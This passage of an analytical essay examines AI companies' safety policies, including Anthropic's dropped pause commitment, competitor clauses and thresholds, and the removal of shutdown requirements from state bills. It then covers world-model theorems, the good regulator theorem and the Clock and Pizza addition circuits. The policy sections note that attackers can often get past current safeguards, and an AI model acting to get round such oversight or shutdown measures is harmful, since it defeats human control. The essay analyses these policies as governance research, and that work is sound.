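| Imitation | An organisation unsure what to do copies one that seems to know | Google DeepMind cites two rivals' policies in 2024 |
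| Professional norms | Experts and associations spread one idea of good practice | METR helps Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024 |

Legal coercion can't explain the first three policies, because no law required them. But governments were already applying milder pressure. Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and OpenAI announced its framework in a document written for the British summit.

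Imitation is a good explanation for the similarities among the early policies. OpenAI called the understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent", Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", and Anthropic described its commitments as a current best guess. A company that is this uncertain has good reason to start from someone else's document, but doing so doesn't test whether another design would have worked better.

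Professional norms became more important as the field organised itself. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it added a citation to a guide on what such frameworks should contain, written by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. METR now offers example drafts that companies can adapt. People also carry ideas between organisations. Holden Karnofsky helped METR word its outline in 2023, and later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy.

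The laws have much the same origins. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the European Union's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution" among largely the same companies, academics and campaign groups. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a California bill that failed in 2024, then chaired a working group on the European code.

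The state laws share arbitrary numbers as well. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. New York's RAISE Act began with different criteria and ended up with California's. Legislators may have good reason to want matching laws, since companies then have only one set of rules to follow. But any shared threshold would serve that purpose, so the match isn't evidence that 10²⁶ is the right one.

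### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic originally described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that commitment.

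The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced thieves, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic commits to delaying development only when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them.

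Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- If one company paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.
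- Governments had moved slowly.
- A single company might find the strongest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, is that companies required to pause when a model crosses a threshold have an incentive to find that it hasn't.

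They also raise serious objections. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have pushed governments and competitors to act. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the commitment was binding. Other companies might weaken their policies in response, without adding the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. If the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

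Williams and Freund still came to see the change more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Their view is reasonable if the doubt was justified, but nobody can now find out whether it was. Anthropic's chief executive has since partly met their objection about regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, including a government power to block risky training.

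Anthropic adds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which is weaker than a commitment to pause. This version dates from July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's website.

### The incentive not to pause alone

Anthropic argues that AI companies share an incentive not to pause alone. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs better safeguards. If both carry on, the chance of a disaster is 6%. If one pauses, it is 5%, and if both pause, it is 1%. A company that pauses alone lowers the risk by only one percentage point and gives up its sales and its place in the race, so neither wants to go first, even though both might gladly pause together.

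Anthropic goes further, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, as if the 5% were really 7%. This may be true if the other company is much less careful. But it assumes that the other company would carry on regardless, and Williams and Freund argue that it might not, given a credible warning.

If the incentive is common, other companies should also want a way out of their safety commitments, and several have one. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework both have a clause on competitors.

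| Date | Document | What may happen if competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | METR's outline | A company that has tried everything else may continue in some scenarios, but must admit to its staff, board and government that this is no longer safe |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
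| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Early 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | It may lower its requirements, but must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor |
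| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | It starts from a lower level and commits to more only if it leads or its competitors have strong safeguards |

The spread of these clauses is what we would expect if competition pushed every company the same way. But the clauses, like the policies themselves, were not independent discoveries, because METR had suggested such a clause in its original outline. Anthropic's history is better evidence of the incentive, because its exception grew wider with each major version while the company remained very conscious of its competitors and the cost of the next safeguards.

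METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, but because of these clauses, some of those commitments already depended on what competitors did. The count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so anyone updating it would also have to decide whether version 3.4 still qualifies.

A common incentive can also make everyone leave out something that safety requires. CSIS reports that California's failed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. New York also removed a ban on releasing models that pose too great a risk. CSIS attributes such removals largely to industry opposition. The bills' agreement is therefore evidence of what companies would accept, but very weak evidence about whether a shutdown requirement or a release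 ban is necessary.

### Necessary for safety, for legitimacy or by law?

"Companies need a safety policy" can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The legal claim is the easiest to check. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A published framework is therefore strictly necessary for those companies if they want to obey the law. But the requirement is narrower than most companies' policies. For example, a company has to disclose whether it uses outside auditors but doesn't have to use any.

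The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice adds the details, including risk tiers based on what a model can do. Signing the code is voluntary, so developers must fulfil the Act's general duties but don't have to follow the code's way of doing so. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which suggests that the law doesn't require the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in its present form.

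A company may also need a safety policy for governments, customers and the public to accept it as legitimate. METR designed its outline to appeal both to people who want AI development to stop and to people who think it is too early to worry. The complaints about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy show that a policy affects how much people trust a company. Still, companies can operate without a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

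Those six companies don't show that policies are unnecessary for safety. A company may operate for years without a disaster because its models are too weak to cause one, or because it has been lucky. There is also a good argument for part of the design, regardless of how many companies use it. A company can't respond to a dangerous ability it doesn't know about, so it needs a way to find out what its models can do before someone misuses them.

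This argument doesn't show that the company needs fixed thresholds, a list of safeguards for each one or a commitment to pause. Anthropic has replaced its detailed lists for future models with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. International standards for risk management offer older designs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares these standards with the companies' policies and looks for ways to use each to improve the other.

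Even the commitment to pause may not be necessary for restraint. In April 2026, two months after dropping that commitment, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this, and that another company might have decided differently. The decision shows that a company can exercise restraint without a commitment, but one case is not enough to show that companies will do so reliably.

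### How good are the policies?

When a steep roof survives a winter, we learn that it can bear the snow. We know much less about safety policies, because none has clearly faced the kind of catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. So the fact that companies keep their policies is weak evidence that the policies work, let alone that they are necessary.

Independent assessments have been mostly critical. CSIS summarises several:

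- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals". Only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.
- SaferAI rated every company's risk management as weak or very weak, with a top score of 34%.
- A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading companies a C or worse.
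- The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards.

The first three results depend on the graders' standards, and a company could score badly because it discloses little. These results still make it hard to treat agreement among the policies as a sign that the companies have found what works. For example, all twelve policies in METR's count include safeguards on released models, and the International AI Safety Report found weaknesses in such safeguards.

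The policies have had some practical effect. Anthropic says that it developed better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons because of its policy, and that it put the required protections in place in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can partly test the filters by trying to get past them.

Thresholds have been harder to put into practice. One of Anthropic's applies when AI speeds up research enough to double the pace of overall AI progress. The company revised the definition twice between February and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

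Five days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but doesn't require a pause. The previous policy set a lower threshold, a model that could fully do the job of a junior researcher, and would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

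## What can establish necessity when convergence cannot?

Twelve similar safety policies or eleven similar coding agents can't show how an untried design would have performed. To find out whether a design is necessary, researchers can try to prove that no alternative exists, search for one, or remove the design and see what happens.

### A proof about world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could come from agents that react to the world without an internal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. It defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

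The proof makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The chance of each result depends only on the current state and action, and never changes.
- Given the same goal and the same history, the agent always makes the same choice.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent is at least 90% as good as a perfect one.

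Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, but we don't know that figure. We let the robot choose between two tasks. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most r times. Or it can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than r times.

When r is 6, the green task has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect robot presses green. When r is 7, that chance falls to 38%, so it presses red. We see only which button it presses, but we can work out from the switch between 6 and 7 that the door opens on about 65% to 74% of pushes. A robot with no information about the door would get some of these choices wrong. We could recover the whole world model by asking similar questions about every state and action.

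Imperfect agents make the switch less precise. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, an agent that is 90% as good as possible on goals with 101 sub-goals gives an error of at most 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.02. Even an agent only 10% as good as possible gives an error of at most 0.07 on goals with 1,001 sub-goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the error for the 90% agent with 1,001 sub-goals could be 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself (0.001), so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

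The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. A robot that only has to open the door on its next move needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent has a separate part that simulates the world or that it plans ahead. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model. The title *General agents contain world models* is therefore closer to what the paper proves than its other title, *General agents need world models*.

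### How realistic are the assumptions?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is reliably good at everything. They prove that, for any fixed standard of performance, an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only its goal and current state will fall short on some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 500 steps is less than 1% as good as possible overall.

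This is a good reason not to expect any agent to contain a complete and ever more accurate model. It does less damage to the theorem for goals of a fixed length, because the proof uses only n goals like the choice between the buttons. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the model they recovered from its choices still had a low average error.

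Lu and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee. An agent that does well on goals that depend on one step must have accurate information about that step. For example, an agent that shops online must have accurate information about what happens when it submits the checkout form, but its information about pages it never needs can be badly wrong. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's information but can't discover how the world works.

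Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. These agents must be more than half as good as a perfect one, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the buttons would always be at least half as good, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

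The extended theorem holds even for an agent that can't see anything, because the goals are about the real state of the world and the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. There is also no deadline, so after pressing the right button the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might be false if the agent lost points for taking too long. It may also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

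An agent with one goal needs far less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially knows nothing about a world with n states and m actions. Learning the best policy for one reward function gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the world would need 1,900 separate probabilities. The theorem therefore depends mostly on the range of goals, and a specialist that performs perfectly may contain very little of a world model.

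### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem is much weaker, though much more famous. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, say that it changes model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who wants to control a system. They also apply it to the brain, which they say must model its environment to be an efficient regulator.

Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a heating controller sometimes turns the heat on in a cold room and sometimes leaves it off, and the room ends up at different temperatures. Choosing one of these responses more often would make the temperature more predictable, so the best regulator never mixes responses that have different outcomes. If it mixes responses with the same outcome, we can simplify it by keeping just one. The simplest of the best regulators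 therefore always responds to the same state in the same way. They call this fixed rule a model of the system.

The proof has several problems:

- Conant and Ashby concede that some equally good regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". The word "every" in the title is therefore wrong even by their own account.
- The fixed rule can be to do the same thing in every state, as Richens and colleagues point out. A lamp that is always on keeps a windowless corridor equally bright day and night, but it would be odd to call it a model of the time of day.
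- A predictable outcome can be a bad one. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a city where the streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tried to clean them would sometimes fail, so it could get a more predictable result by doing nothing.

Another commenter defends the theorem on the last point, saying that "good" only means keeping things regular. The proof does use that meaning, but Conant and Ashby introduce the subject differently. Their example of a typical act of regulation is a hunter trying to hit a pheasant, and by their later definition a hunter who never fires would be a perfect regulator.

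*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what counts as a model. It proves that whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs that it updates as it senses the world. This covers every successful regulator, but only because the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. The new claim is easier to defend because it is less specific, just as it is easier to defend the claim that animals in cold seas need insulation than the claim that they need blubber.

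People still cite the title as though it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, describes the theorem as stating that every good regulator must contain a model of its system. Richens and colleagues avoid the lamp problem by requiring success at many different multi-step goals, which no agent could achieve by always doing the same thing.

### Selection theorems

The theorem about world models belongs to a wider programme. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) asks what kinds of internal structure a selection process, such as natural selection, AI training or competition between firms, will favour across a broad range of environments. A selection theorem answers part of that question, such as whether successful agents have goals, what form those goals take or how the agents represent the world.

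The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a penny to swap the pear for a plum, and a penny to swap the plum for the apple. They can repeat these swaps until they run out of money. The theorems show that any strategy no other strategy beats in this sense is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Wentworth warns that the assumptions don't fit real agents very well. The conclusion also covers only what agents do, and very different machinery could produce the same behaviour.

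*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems with weaker assumptions. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of tests, and it may choose partly at random. If it can't see the whole state of the world, it needs memory. Suppose an agent sees the same thing after two different histories, but should bet on rain after one and on sunshine after the other. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it will bet the same way after both and will sometimes lose.

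Nayebi stresses that these results depend on the tests. An agent doesn't need to remember a difference that never affects the right answer. Even a perfect record of simple bets reveals little about probabilities, since an agent should bet on rain whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To tell the two apart, we would have to offer bets at different odds.

One of the results is a proof that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, their memories must match apart from the labels. This may not apply to real neural networks, which probably store many distinctions that no test requires. Agents facing different tests need not converge at all.

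The most ambitious selection theorem would show that any system able to steer distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a process that searches for good actions. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes this as a possible "holy grail" that nobody had yet proved. Richens and colleagues have since proved a result about world models in agents with many goals, but their theorem allows the gigantic table, which doesn't search.

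Selection theorems also usually show only that the alternatives perform worse, and selection may not eliminate worse designs. For example, eleven of Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria went without a useful ability for 65,000 generations. Like the theorems about power-seeking, a selection theorem applies to a real system only if its assumptions fit that system.

### Searching for another way to add

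Even without a proof, a search can refute a claim of necessity. A clear example comes from small neural networks that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because counting starts again after 12. Researchers have trained networks to add on larger clocks, such as one with 59 hours.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method such a network uses, which researchers now call the Clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It then multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles. In our example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

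If several networks had learned this method, we might have concluded that networks need it to add on a clock. But Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that use another method, called Pizza. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then find the point halfway between the two being added. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

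The two methods can be told apart by their signals for the right answer when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between such numbers is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so a Pizza network's signal is weak, while a Clock network's is not. Pizza networks can still answer correctly because they use several circles with different arrangements, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through that part of the network.

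Which method a network learns depends partly on its architecture. Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs together, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues found Pizza in small networks whose attention was fixed to give each input the same weight. A search limited to one architecture might have missed Pizza.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that Clock and Pizza are similar at a more abstract level, since both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 15 leave 2 when divided by 3, and several leave 3 when divided by 5, but only 8 does both.

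In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows down the answer. In a Pizza network for a 59-hour clock, one group responded strongly to roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and the right answer is where their strong responses coincide. Because 59 is prime, no spacing divides it evenly, so the scheme is only approximate.

The verdict on necessity therefore depends on the level of description:

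| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Networks must use Clock | False, because Pizza works |
| Networks must combine several approximate clues | Both methods do this, but nobody has shown that every network must |
| Any method of clock addition must combine such clues | False, because a table of all 3,481 sums would work |
| Any method must give the right answer | True, but only because this restates the task |

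The second claim is the most interesting, and more examples of Clock and Pizza would do little to settle it. Researchers would have to train very different networks, or reward networks for avoiding circles. If these attempts failed, we would have some evidence that the scheme is hard for networks to avoid, and more varied attempts would make that evidence stronger.

### Taking a part away

Researchers can also remove a part from a working system. If performance falls, either the part was useful in that system or removing it disturbed something else that was. But other systems may do the same job without that part. For example, removing a supporting wall can bring down a brick house, but a house with a steel frame may not need the wall.

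The rest of a system often adapts to one of its parts. Someone who has used satellite navigation for years may get lost without it, even though people once found their way around the same town with paper maps. Similarly, a neural network's later layers learn to use the outputs of earlier ones. If researchers set some of those outputs to zero, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone.

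Suppose an agent with a memory system solves 70 problems out of 100, but only 40 after its developers remove the memory. They then train it further without the memory, and it solves 68. Most of the original drop occurred because the agent had learned to rely on memory, and it could learn to do without it. If the agent still solved only 40 after the extra training, that would be better evidence that this kind of agent needs memory, though more training or a different design might still succeed.

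A network that still works after losing a part may have a backup for it, just as a person can live with one kidney but not without both. Removing parts one at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that none of them is needed. The test may also be too easy, so researchers should include problems on which the part ought to matter.

| Test | If performance falls | If performance holds up |
|---|---|---|
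| Remove the part | This system probably relied on it | The part may have a backup, or the test may not need it |
| Remove it and retrain | This system couldn't learn to do without it in the time allowed | The task doesn't require the part |
| Build a new system without it | The builders failed to find an alternative | The task doesn't require the part |

The last column applies only if the researchers have checked that no other part of the system now implements the same design. For example, an agent without a memory system might keep notes in a file, in which case it still has a memory. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, is an example of a system built without most of the usual parts.

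The theorem about world models shows that the information is present in an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Removal can help test whether it does. Researchers can look for the matching pattern inside a network, change it, and see whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this experiment to prove that the agent has a world model can be circular, because it already assumes that the agent would respond sensibly to the change. The experiment is more useful for finding out whether the agent relies on that pattern.

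### A procedure for testing a claim

These methods can be combined into a short procedure for testing a claim that convergence shows necessity:

1. State the design, the task, the environment and the starting materials, along with the standard that an alternative has to meet.
2. Find out how many of the arrivals were independent.
3. Search for an alternative, including from unusual starting points.
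4. Remove the design, and let the rest of the system adapt or build a new one without it.
5. Try to prove that no alternative exists, then check which assumptions the proof needs.

Suppose someone notices that several popular sorting algorithms all need about n log n comparisons to put n items in order, and concludes that sorting requires that many. The first step is to make the claim more precise, because "sorting" could mean putting items in order by any method, or only by comparing two items at a time.

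The number of methods is weak evidence for either claim. Programmers learn sorting from much the same textbooks, and many of the methods work by splitting a list into smaller parts. Mergesort, for example, sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the sorted halves.

We can quickly refute the broader claim by searching for an alternative. We can sort 1,000 raffle tickets numbered 1 to 1,000 by putting each ticket in the slot with its number, which takes 1,000 steps and no comparisons. This is also a removal test, since we removed comparisons and rebuilt the method without them.

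The narrower claim has a proof, which a review of Wentworth's post uses to illustrate what selection theorems might achieve. Three cards can be in six orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and some arrangements will need a third. By the same reasoning, any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them will sometimes need at least 8,530 comparisons. Mergesort never needs more than 8,977, so no such method can do much better in the worst case.

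This limit applies to every method of sorting by comparison, including those nobody has invented. It applies to a judge who can only taste two wines at a time and pick the better one, but not to the raffle organiser, who can place each ticket by its number.
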